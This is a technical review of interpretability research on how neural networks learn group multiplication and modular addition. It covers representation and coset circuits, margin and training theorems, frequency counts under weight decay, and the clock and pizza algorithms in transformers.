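Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups. Two were cyclic, of orders 113 and 118, and two consisted of the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. The other three were the group of all permutations of five objects (S₅), the group of all permutations of six (S₆) and the group of even permutations of five. For each group, they trained four transformers and four ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proposed that the networks turn both inputs into representation matrices, multiply the matrices and compute traces.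 The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition is a special case of this method.

They examined one S₅ network with 128 neurons in detail. S₅ has 120 elements and seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The network used two of them: the sign and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which comes from permutation matrices in the same way as the 2 × 2 matrices above. The standard representation accounted for 119 neurons and the sign for seven, while the other two neurons never activated. The traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the standard representation's matrix product from the hidden activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from uniform guessing.

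Across all seven groups and both architectures, the representations a network used explained at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights, averaged over runs. The evidence for matrix multiplication is less direct. The product terms accounted for only 8% to 17% of the variance in the hidden activations, and Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how the ReLUs produce these terms.

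Networks learned different representations in different runs. Over 50 random starts on S₅, they most often learned the sign representation plus the standard one. They learned the other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Symmetry allows these differences because relabeling group elements cannot turn one irreducible representation of S₅ into another, as it can with the frequencies at a prime modulus.

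### The margin theorem for permutations

Morwani and colleagues extended their maximum-margin theorem to groups that have only real irreducible representations. Permutation groups qualify, but cyclic groups of odd order do not, so the result for modular addition is separate. The setting is again a quadratic network trained on the full table, with the L2,3 norm. Let d stand for the dimension of a representation, and let the sums run over all the nontrivial irreducible representations. If the network has at least 2 Σ d³ neurons, the highest margin at norm 1 is

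2 / (3 √(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5),

where |G| is the number of elements in the group. In every network with this margin, each neuron has one representation, and the neurons together use all the nontrivial ones.

The theorem has a further condition:

Σ d^1.5 χ(C) < 0 for every conjugacy class C except the identity's.

A conjugacy class contains all the elements hgh⁻¹ for a fixed g. In the full group of permutations, each class consists of all the permutations with a given cycle pattern. χ(C) is the trace, which is the same for every element of the class C. For S₃, the sum is −1 for the swaps and 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for the cyclic shifts, so the condition holds.

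The condition comes from the proof step that replaces the strongest wrong answer with an average. For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues could weight all the wrong answers equally. For S₃, equal weights would give the highest average to a network of sign neurons, which cannot distinguish the three even permutations. They therefore choose weights that make this average equal for all the representations: 0.150 for each of the three answers that are a swap away from the right one and 0.275 for each of the other two. The condition guarantees that the weights are positive, which they must be to form an average.

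The condition holds for permutations of up to five objects, though only narrowly at five, where the sum for the cycles of length five is −0.30. When the condition fails, each neuron in a maximum-margin network still has a single representation, but some representations may be missing from the network.

To test the theorem on S₅, Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 2,000 quadratic neurons, more than the required 1,190, for 75,000 steps with a weak L2,3 penalty. The margin approached the predicted value of about 0.00013, and each neuron ended up with a single representation. Higher-dimensional representations had more neurons, as in the network constructed for the proof. The ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues typically used only two representations, so the theorem's result that a network uses all of them does not carry over to those networks.

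### Representations or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of ReLU network on S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation depends on subgroups, which are subsets that are themselves groups. In S₃, the two permutations that leave the last object in place form a subgroup. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. If the fixed permutation acts after those in the subgroup, there are three cosets, each containing the permutations that send the last object to a particular position. If it acts before them, each coset contains the permutations that send a particular object to the last position.

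A neuron can use cosets to test one fact about a product ab in S₃, such as whether ab, with b acting first, moves the first object to position 3. This happens when b moves that object to some position j and a moves the object at j to position 3. Suppose the three positions are assigned the numbers 2, 0 and −2. Let v(b) be minus the number of the position to which b moves the first object, and let u(a) be the number of the position from which a moves an object to position 3. Then u(a) + v(b) is zero exactly when ab moves the first object to position 3. The neuron is active when the sum is positive, and the output layer can then lower the logits of all permutations that move the first object to position 3. A second neuron with reversed signs covers the negative sums. Nine such tests are enough to identify any permutation in S₃, and 25 are enough in S₅.

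Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ for the one that best fitted each neuron. In most neurons, the weights were almost perfectly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. They then changed 128 trained S₅ networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the coset account is right:

| Change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 1% |
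| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |

The sign tests fit the coset explanation because a coset neuron depends on its two contributions canceling, and reversing both signs preserves the cancellation. The absolute value responds to both positive and negative sums, so one absolute-value neuron can replace two ReLU neurons.

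Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for matrix representations is equally consistent with a network that uses cosets. In S₃, for example, the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position is 3 if c = ab, 1 if they differ by a swap, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 and −1, the traces of the two-dimensional representation. A network that counts shared cosets can therefore have the same logits as one that multiplies matrices. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication inside their networks.

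However, cosets cannot explain Fourier features in general, because networks also learn waves when trained on cyclic groups of prime order. The only subgroups of such a group are the identity alone and the whole group, so it has no useful cosets.

### One structure behind both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that produces both patterns. In S₃ it is an equilateral triangle in the plane of zero-sum lists, whose corners the 2 × 2 matrices ρ exchange with one another. Choose two corners q and q′, which may be the same, and a direction r. A neuron of the kind that Wu and colleagues describe has the weights

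u(a) = q · ρ(a)r, v(b) = −r · ρ(b)q′, w(c) = −q · ρ(c)q′.

All three lists come from a single representation. They are also constant on cosets, each taking at most three values, because the matrices can only move a corner to another corner. Wu and colleagues proved that any list with both properties must have this form.

A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of corners, or nine for S₃, all with the same direction r. When we add up their outputs, the logit for c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity for the right answer. If the corners are at distance 1 from the center and their dot products with r are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1. The circuit works with ordinary ReLUs and explains the step that Chughtai and colleagues did not.

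It also suggests why their networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅ more often than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest set of points that the standard representation exchanges has five members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation needs ten points and 100 neurons. Across all the representations of S₅, the smaller this set was, the more often networks learned the representation.

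Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. For each of 100 networks trained on S₅, a program built an idealized network that follows the circuit exactly. Because of symmetry, checking the idealized network on one input is enough to verify it on all of them. The program then bounded how far the real network's logits could be from the idealized ones. Wherever the correct answer's logit in the idealized network exceeds the others by more than that bound, the real network must also be correct.

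The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Most of the other bounds were close to zero, so the average was 50.4%. The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. Many networks with poor bounds departed from the circuit because r varied between neurons or some pairs of points were missing. The explanation is therefore well supported for about half the networks and incomplete for the rest.

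A similar program based on cosets alone gave a bound of 0% for every network. This does not refute the coset account, because the bound also depends on how the researchers turned an informal explanation into a program. But Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm and got qualitatively similar results, so passing those tests is only weak evidence for the coset account.

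### A theorem about training on any finite group

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyzes how training produces these features in quadratic networks with separate input weights, trained with the cross-entropy loss on the full multiplication table of any finite group. In the first stage of training, each of a neuron's three weight vectors keeps a length of 1, and a small fixed factor scales the output. This keeps the logits small, so the neurons train almost independently.

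For each irreducible representation, let U, V and W be the Fourier coefficients of the neuron's first input, second input and output lists. They are d × d matrices. The neuron's energy is

Ω = Σ d · tr(W*VU),

where the sum runs over the nontrivial irreducible representations and W* is the conjugate transpose of W. Up to a constant factor, Ω is the neuron's average lead from the margin theorem, which gradient flow increases while the logits are small.

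According to the theorem, a neuron with random starting weights converges, with probability 1, to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The surviving matrices U, V and W all have rank one, so each is a column times a row. They also align, with W a positive multiple of VU and two similar relations giving U and V in terms of the other matrices.

Matrices collapse to rank one for the same reason that neurons keep one frequency. For example, if U, V and W are all diagonal, splitting their strength between two diagonal entries lowers the energy, just as splitting it between two frequencies does.

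The neurons that Wu and colleagues describe fit this pattern. Their weights have rank one, and the weights align because each pair of lists shares one of the vectors q, q′ and r. The theorem accounts for the single representation and the alignment, but not for the cosets. The energy does not change when q, q′ and r rotate together, so the theorem does not force q and q′ onto the corners of a triangle.

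The proof must rule out every other point where the gradient of Ω is zero and training could stop. Points with negative energy, and some with zero energy, can attract only neurons in which each representation starts with exactly the same size in all three lists. From any other start, converging to a point with negative energy would make the differences in size grow without limit, but the fixed lengths prevent this. The remaining unwanted points are strict saddles, from which the energy rises in at least one direction. For example, an aligned neuron split equally between two frequencies is at a saddle, because any small advantage for one frequency grows. The set of starting weights that lead to a saddle has zero volume, so a random start almost surely misses it.

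The theorem describes an approximate loss in the limit of infinite training time. The proof that training on the true loss follows nearly the same path covers only a finite time, although a smaller output scale keeps the two paths closer. Ordinary training also does not hold the weight lists at a fixed length. In the second stage, only the output scales change, and the loss goes to zero if the first stage has already given every right answer the highest logit. The paper proves this condition only for commutative groups without nontrivial real representations.

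*Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a noncommutative group of order 21. Its elements can be written as the maps from n to mn + k modulo 7, where m is 1, 2 or 4. The group has three one-dimensional and two three-dimensional representations. The three-dimensional ones are complex, so Morwani and colleagues' theorem does not cover this group. After 10,000 steps of first-stage training, each of the 512 neurons had settled on one representation and its conjugate. The surviving matrices were close to rank one, and the network computed all 441 products correctly.

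The theorem does not determine which representation wins. In experiments on permutations of four objects, higher-dimensional representations won more often, although lower-dimensional ones can reach a higher energy. A random weight list has, on average, a share d²/|G| of its squared length in a representation of dimension d. For four objects, this share is 38% for each three-dimensional representation and 4% for the sign representation. This initial advantage outweighed the difference in energy, whereas Marchetti and colleagues' theory of very small starting weights predicts an advantage for low dimensions. The ReLU networks trained on S₅ did not fit either rule well. The two four-dimensional representations have identical energy functions and equal starting shares, so the quadratic theory predicts that they win equally often, but one won clearly more often in the ReLU networks.

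### What the theorem implies for modular addition

For addition modulo an odd number p, the coefficients are single complex numbers, so the rank-one condition holds automatically. The energy reduces to the sum of amplitude products from the margin proof, and the alignment of the matrices reduces to φᵤ + φᵥ = φ_w. The theorem then implies that each neuron ends up with one frequency and aligned phases. Unlike He and colleagues' earlier theorems for modular addition, it does not require a neuron to start with a single frequency or with frequencies of equal size. Memana's counterexample does not contradict the theorem, because the neuron in it uses ReLU and its weight vectors can change length.

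For odd moduli and shared input weights, He and colleagues also report a proof that, in a very wide network, the winning frequencies and the phases are spread evenly enough to give the right answer the highest logit. They do not prove a corresponding result for noncommutative groups, where the neurons could in principle leave out a representation that the network needs.

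## Where trained networks depart from the theorems

The strongest theorems so far describe quadratic neurons trained on the full table, under a penalty or constraint chosen to suit them. Researchers more often train ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, and many of these networks have several layers or a trainable embedding, which turns each number into a vector before it reaches the hidden neurons. These networks still learn waves, but each ReLU neuron keeps some strength at frequencies other than its main one because of the shape of the ReLU function. Networks with embeddings or extra layers also use far fewer than (p − 1)/2 frequencies. No one has proven why, though a short calculation about weight decay suggests an explanation.

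### Extra frequencies in ReLU neurons

Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with an L2 penalty at p = 71. Around 90% of each neuron's input power (squared amplitude) lay at its strongest frequency, compared with almost exactly 100% in their quadratic network.

He and colleagues explain where the rest comes from by calculating the gradient for a ReLU neuron whose weights are pure waves with aligned phases. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the linear half adds the same amount to every answer. For the other half, take all the pairs with a + b = c. Since

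cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2 cos(ωc/2 + φ) · cos(ω(a − b)/2),

the neuron's total response to these pairs is proportional to |cos(ωc/2 + φ)|. The push on the output weight w(c) is this quantity minus its average over all answers. A squaring neuron would give a pure cosine here, but the absolute value of a cosine has sharp corners, and it takes many waves to build them:

push on w(c) ∝ cos(θ)/3 − cos(2θ)/15 + cos(3θ)/35 − …, where θ = ωc + 2φ.

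The first wave has the neuron's own frequency and the aligned phase. The others have two, three or more times that frequency.

For the input weights, the push is proportional to |sin θ| cos θ, with θ = ωa + φ. It is zero at the crest of the wave. A number at the crest keeps the neuron active whatever the other number is, so the neuron responds linearly, and its output weights sum to zero over all the answers. Training therefore strengthens the slopes of the wave more than its crests, which adds odd multiples of the main frequency. For large p, the sizes of the pushes relative to the main one are:

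| Multiple of the main frequency | Push on output weights | Push on input weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.14 |

(The printed proposition lists the odd-only rule under the output weights, but the derivation and the experiment both place it in the input weights.)

He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with p = 23, starting each neuron at a single frequency. After 30,000 steps, a neuron that began at frequency 1 also had small components at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights and at 2 and 3 in its output weights. Multiples of a neuron's starting frequency can be hard to recognize because they wrap around modulo 23. For a neuron of frequency 9, the triple is 27, which equals 4 modulo 23.

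A pure wave is therefore not the best shape for a ReLU neuron. Mixing in some of these multiples raises the average lead of the right answer, even with the length of the weights held fixed. The calculation does not predict 0.9, because it covers only one gradient step from a pure wave, and the gradient changes as the weights do. For comparison, an input list whose third multiple has a third of the main wave's amplitude has exactly 90% of its power at the main frequency.

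Multiples do not explain every impurity. McCracken and colleagues found secondary frequencies mainly in narrow networks, and these became rarer as the layers widened. In networks far wider than the task needs, they also found a few neurons with half a normal frequency, which the theorems do not allow for.

In an extreme case, the single ReLU neuron that Memana studied can end with equal strength at every frequency. This result also holds for smoothed versions of ReLU that are exactly flat for negative inputs, and for gradient descent with fixed steps. It does not cover Adam, and it remains open whether the result holds for activations that are positive everywhere, such as softplus.

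### Swapping the activation after training

If ReLU changes the shape of the waves, a theory based on squaring might seem to describe a different kind of network. The activation-swapping test of He and colleagues suggests that the difference matters little once training is over. The full results, for the ReLU network trained at p = 23, extend the pattern beyond squares and cubes:

| Activation | Loss | Accuracy |
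|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 0.000000012 | 100% |
| Absolute value | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% |
| x⁴ | 0.000031 | 100% |
| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| eˣ | 0.00065 | 100% |
| log(1 + e²ˣ) | 0.0012 | 100% |
| x | 4.2 | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.9 | 3.6% |

The two failures have a higher loss than uniform guessing, which would give 3.1.

The aligned phases explain the pattern. If one neuron has input phase φ and output phase 2φ, and a second neuron's input phase is half a turn further along, the second's output phase is a full turn further along. Both neurons therefore have the same output weights w(c), but their summed inputs are x and −x. Together they contribute w(c) · (σ(x) + σ(−x)). Any odd function, such as x or x³, cancels in this sum, and any even function doubles. With ReLU the sum is |x|, so a network with evenly spread phases computes the same outputs as one built from absolute values.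 The exponential works because it has an even part as well as an odd one.

This argument depends on the phases being spread out, which quadratic networks need too. When He and colleagues confined the phases in their hand-built networks to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82 even with all 11 frequencies. When they confined the phases to two fifths of the circle, the loss was 0.002.

### Why ordinary weight decay might favor few frequencies

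The maximum-margin theorem requires a network to use every frequency, but the main transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues relied on only five of 56. ReLU and the L2 penalty are not enough to make a network use so few frequencies, because the ReLU network of Morwani and colleagues had both and its neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies.

The size of the effect may depend on how the penalty matches the network's degree, which is 3 for quadratic networks. The L2,3 norm matches that degree, but ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. If n equal quadratic neurons share a total squared weight of 1, each has length 1/√n, and their combined output is

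n · (1/√n)³ = 1/√n

times the output of one neuron with all the weight. Four neurons produce half as much as one. Concentrating the weight therefore pays, until too few waves are left for the errors to cancel.

The same reasoning applies to frequencies. If F frequencies share the squared weight equally and each has its own weights, the height of each cosine score in a network of degree ν is proportional to 1/F^(ν/2). The table compares three choices of frequencies at p = 113. The middle row uses the five frequencies of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, with equal strengths. The last three columns give the right answer's lead for a fixed sum of squared weights, relative to the height of a single frequency's score.

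| Frequencies used | Lead if every cosine has height 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 5 (14, 35, 41, 42, 52) | 2.41 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.096 |
| All 56 | 56.5 | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.018 |

At degree 2, using all 56 frequencies gives about twice the lead of using only the five. At degree 3, the five frequencies give 1.6 times the lead of all 56, and at degree 4 they give more than five times the lead. A single frequency gives the smallest lead of the three choices at every degree.

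A ReLU network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs has degree 2, so the calculation agrees with the even spread that Morwani and colleagues found. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer raises the degree to 3. McCracken and colleagues tested both changes in ReLU networks at moduli from 59 to 66 and found that either one reduced the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a few. They write that they do not know why.

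The calculation is not a proof, because it compares only three finished networks, assumes that the unwanted waves cancel exactly, and does not show that training finds the best one. A trainable embedding could also produce the same result by changing how the network trains. All the neurons receive their inputs through the embedding, so a frequency that happens to grow there early becomes stronger for every neuron, much as a strong frequency in a fixed encoding does. Training the same network with penalties of different exponents and counting its frequencies would help distinguish the two explanations.

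The loss function also matters. Tian's quadratic networks have degree 3 and were trained with weight decay, yet they kept every frequency because the squared loss cannot reach zero without all of them. The concentration appeared instead within each frequency, where only four or six neurons stayed active.

### Few frequencies does not mean few neurons

In a ReLU network with several layers, splitting a neuron into two smaller copies can leave both the output and the penalty (the sum of squared weights) unchanged. But dividing the weights among more frequencies increases the penalty, because each frequency needs its own weights in every layer.

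*Grokking Can Be Steered* provides evidence that the number of neurons a trained network uses depends on the learning rule. The experiments used ReLU networks at p = 31 with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. After training with Adam and L2 regularization, the first layer had an effective size of about 154 neurons, judged by how evenly the outgoing weights were distributed, and about 84 neurons had almost no outgoing weight. A second set of runs rescaled the gradients so that every first-layer neuron received a gradient of the same size. The effective size rose to 254, while the training loss, the average margin and the total size of the weights stayed within a few percent of their values in the first set. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

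Both sets of networks used the same Fourier algorithm. When the network first fitted its training data, nearly all its neurons had similar outgoing weights. The unused neurons appeared afterward, during the delay before generalization. With 2,048 neurons per layer, the effective size was 332 under the ordinary rule and 2,046 under the equalized one. The number of active neurons therefore reflects the optimizer more than what modular addition requires.

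### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues proved that a network can separate the right answer from the wrong ones with a number of frequencies that grows only like the logarithm of the modulus. They assume that the logits are a plain sum of m cosine scores with randomly chosen frequencies. For a modulus n, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

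m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough at n = 113, seven at n = 1,009 and 13 at a modulus of about a million.

A wrong answer gets a high total score only if nearly all the frequencies give it a high score, and each extra random frequency reduces the chance of this by a roughly constant factor. There are n − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so the number of frequencies needed grows like log n.

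Their experiments agree with this growth rate. They trained ordinary feedforward networks and two kinds of transformer on moduli spanning several orders of magnitude, including primes, powers of two and other composites. In all three designs, a logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies. Networks with only one frequency were rare and appeared only at extreme training settings.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but it does not explain why trained networks end up with about that many. Its formula has no penalty for extra weights, so adding more frequencies would still increase the correct answer's lead. Weight decay could supply that penalty. The theorem also assumes cosine scores, so it does not explain why networks learn Fourier features.

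### The approximate Chinese remainder account

McCracken and colleagues interpret the small number of frequencies using the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, a number's remainders for those factors determine the number. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. A person could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and then finding the number that fits both results. A modulus n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so the number of separate additions also grows at most logarithmically with n.

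Some waves do this kind of sorting exactly. At modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, which form a coset. At the prime modulus 67, the wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly only after 67 numbers, but a step of 6 shifts it by just 1/67 of a cycle. The numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 therefore have similar values, as do 61 and 55 on the other side of 0. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

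McCracken and colleagues proved that a first-layer ReLU neuron with a single frequency and aligned phases is active on an approximate coset containing the right answer. Neurons with different frequencies give overlapping sets, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them. This account applies equally to prime and composite moduli, and it connects modular addition with the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues described for permutations. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group, but they did not test groups between the cyclic groups of modular addition and the permutation groups.

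The account is less specific than it sounds, because its definition puts almost no limit on how far an approximate coset may extend. The region where any single wave is positive automatically qualifies, so the cosine scores already contain most of what the account describes. A more distinctive prediction is that networks prefer exact cosets where the modulus allows them. Networks of every design showed this preference at modulus 66, but McCracken and colleagues also report that networks trained on composite moduli often learned only one frequency with exact cosets, alongside others without them.

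### Why a circle instead of a simplex

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that the embeddings and output weights of networks trained on modular addition lie on circles in two dimensions. Research on image classifiers had suggested that the output weights would span many more dimensions. Late in training, a classifier with K balanced classes tends to spread its output weight vectors as far apart as possible, a pattern called neural collapse. The vectors then point to the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, which needs K − 1 dimensions. For addition modulo 97, that would be 96 dimensions.

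They compare the two shapes using output vectors of length 1. For many classes, the simplex has only a bounded advantage in cross-entropy, about 0.236 at the setting they use as an example. The circle has a growing advantage in regularization. If the output matrix is a product of two matrices and weight decay acts on both, the effective penalty is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size in each independent direction. At K = 97, this sum is √(2K) = 13.9 for the circle and √(K(K − 1)) = 96.5 for the simplex. The circle has the lower total once the strength of the penalty exceeds

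0.236 / (96.5 − 13.9) ≈ 0.0029,

and this threshold shrinks like 1/K.

Tan and colleagues also explain why the embeddings would end up in a plane if the output weights do. The gradient that reaches a hidden vector is a combination of the output weight vectors. When these lie in one plane, the loss can move the embeddings only within a matching plane, and weight decay shrinks their components outside it. Within the plane, equal spacing around a circle gives the lowest cross-entropy. The argument assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane, and it treats each hidden vector as approximately a linear function of the sum of two embeddings.

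Suppose each answer has a position on one circle per frequency, and the circles have equal radii. With one frequency, the answers form a circle. With all 48 frequencies at p = 97, they form a simplex, in which every pair of different answers has the same dot product because the cosines always sum to −0.5. The maximum-margin solution for quadratic networks uses all the frequencies, so it has the outputs that neural collapse predicts. Five frequencies need ten dimensions, and the singular values sum to 31.1, about a third of the simplex's total.

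The comparison by Tan and colleagues makes a single circle look better than it is. At their example setting, the right answer gets a probability of only about 2% on the circle and 3% on the simplex, so neither resembles a trained network. A single circle could match the simplex's lead for the right answer only if the product of output-weight length and hidden-vector length were about 480 times larger, and the comparison does not account for that increase. Their argument gives networks a good reason to avoid the full simplex, but the right answer's narrow lead on a single circle is an equally good reason to use several circles.

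### Other architectures

Deeper networks still use waves, but their later layers can combine them differently. In feedforward networks with one to four hidden layers, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted sums of waves in a and waves in b, and the networks kept perfect accuracy. In transformers, such sums described the first layer well, but describing later layers also required waves in a + b. How attention affects this is part of the difference between the clock and pizza algorithms.

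Recurrent networks learn a similar solution. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found that these networks have low-rank weight matrices and that individual components correspond to particular frequencies. The networks tolerated the removal of any one frequency, but performance fell sharply as more were removed. A sum of cosine scores would behave this way, because the remaining frequencies can still separate the right answer from the others until too few are left.

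Language models that do ordinary addition also represent numbers with waves, but none of these theorems covers them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a number's internal vector as a helix, with a straight part that grows with the number and waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The wave of period 10, for example, distinguishes last digits. *Close enough?* (2026) summarizes a related study by Zhou and colleagues, in which feedforward layers used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer and attention layers used fast waves for its remainders. A model needs both because ordinary addition does not wrap around. The periods also fit decimal notation, whereas nothing in the task favors one frequency over another when a network is trained on a prime modulus from one-hot inputs.

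## Clock or pizza: what Fourier theory does not predict in transformers

The theorems that derive Fourier features from ordinary training do not cover the attention layer that a transformer has between its embedding and its hidden neurons. Zhong and colleagues found transformers that place the numbers on circles but combine them in two different ways, called the clock and the pizza. The theory explains the circles but not the choice of method. Even in networks without attention, the logits can resemble those of either method, depending on how the phases of the two inputs vary from neuron to neuron.

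### Adding angles and averaging points

In both methods, the embedding places each number a on a circle at the point (cos ωa, sin ωa), with ω = 2πk/p. A network usually has several such circles, each with its own frequency k. In the example 5 + 4 = 2 (mod 7), with k = 1, the point for 5 is (−0.223, −0.975) and the point for 4 is (−0.901, −0.434).

The clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

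cos(ω(a + b)) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.223

sin(ω(a + b)) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.975

The result is the point for 2. Its dot product with each candidate's own point then gives the cosine score.

Attention can multiply directly, which a ReLU layer cannot. It replaces the vector at one position with a weighted mixture of vectors from all positions, and the weights depend on the inputs. If a weight contains a wave in one number and the vector it multiplies contains a wave in the other, the mixture contains the product of the two waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that, in a model that generates images of the answers, one factor came from the attention weights and the other from the vectors being mixed. The products were already present before the next activation function.

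The pizza averages the two points instead. For 5 and 4 the midpoint is (−0.562, −0.704), and in general it is

cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

The second factor depends only on a + b, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the center of the circle. The region closest to each line forms two opposite slices, which gives the method its name. The first factor determines how far from the center the midpoint lies. These are the pairs whose answer is 2:

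| Pair | Midpoint | Distance from center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | (0.623, 0.782) | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | (−0.562, −0.704) | 0.901 |
| 0 + 2 | (0.389, 0.487) | 0.623 |
| 6 + 3 | (−0.139, −0.174) | 0.223 |

The midpoint's angle is half of the angle for a + b, possibly plus half a turn, so the network still has to double it. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. For the midpoint (x, y) of 5 and 4,

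|x| − |y| = −0.143 and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.794.

This is roughly the point for 2, shrunk toward the center. Its dot products with the points for 1, 2 and 3 are 0.53, 0.81 and 0.47, so the correct answer, 2, has the largest. Trained networks use more neurons and get a better approximation. One network without attention, which Zhong and colleagues examined weight by weight, used 44 neurons for a single circle.

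The two methods therefore produce different logits:

clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, as 6 and 3 do. With an odd modulus they are never exactly opposite, but at p = 59 the factor falls as low as 0.027. Using several circles helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others.

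### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers at p = 59, one with ordinary trained attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives every position the same weight whatever the inputs are, so it can add vectors but not multiply them. The researchers used two measurements to tell the clock and pizza methods apart.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embedding vectors. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the vectors for a and b, averaged over a sample of triples (a, b, c). A pizza uses only the sum of the vectors, so the two gradients are identical and the measure is 1. If a clock multiplies the coordinates exactly as above, the angle between its gradients is ω(a − b), and their cosine similarity averages to zero over all pairs. The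 constant-attention transformer scored 99.37%. The trained-attention one scored 33.36%, which is well below a pizza's score but above an ideal clock's score of zero.

Distance irrelevance looks only at the logits of right answers. It is

(spread of the right logits among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs),

where the spread is the standard deviation and the numerator is an average over all differences. In a pizza, a − b determines the right logit, so the ratio is near 0. The constant-attention transformer scored 0.17 and the trained-attention one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

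A high distance irrelevance is harder to interpret than a low one. In an ideal clock all the correct logits are equal, so the ratio is 0/0, and in a real clock it reflects whatever noise remains. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat a low value as the decisive sign of a pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports an intervention that kept only one circle of the embedding. In the constant-attention transformer, the pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. With only its main circle, this transformer's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero at particular values of a − b. The trained-attention transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

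### Attention strength, width and depth

To find out where networks switch from one method to the other, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α. Each attention matrix becomes

α · (trained attention) + (1 − α) · (constant attention),

so α = 0 gives the first transformer and α = 1 the second. They trained one-layer transformers at random rates, first with a fixed width of 128 and then with widths from 32 to 512.

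At low attention rates the networks were mostly pizzas, and at high rates mostly clocks. The boundary moved to higher rates almost linearly as the width increased. Zhong and colleagues located it by logistic regression, using cut-offs of 98% for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance. They plot the boundary but do not give a formula for it. Intermediate scores near the boundary suggest mixed networks, which could use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

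They attribute the effect of width to the other layers gaining capacity as they get wider, while an attention weight remains a single number. However, at a width of 1,024 with full attention, they needed several tries to get a pizza, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. The same architecture can therefore learn different methods in different runs.

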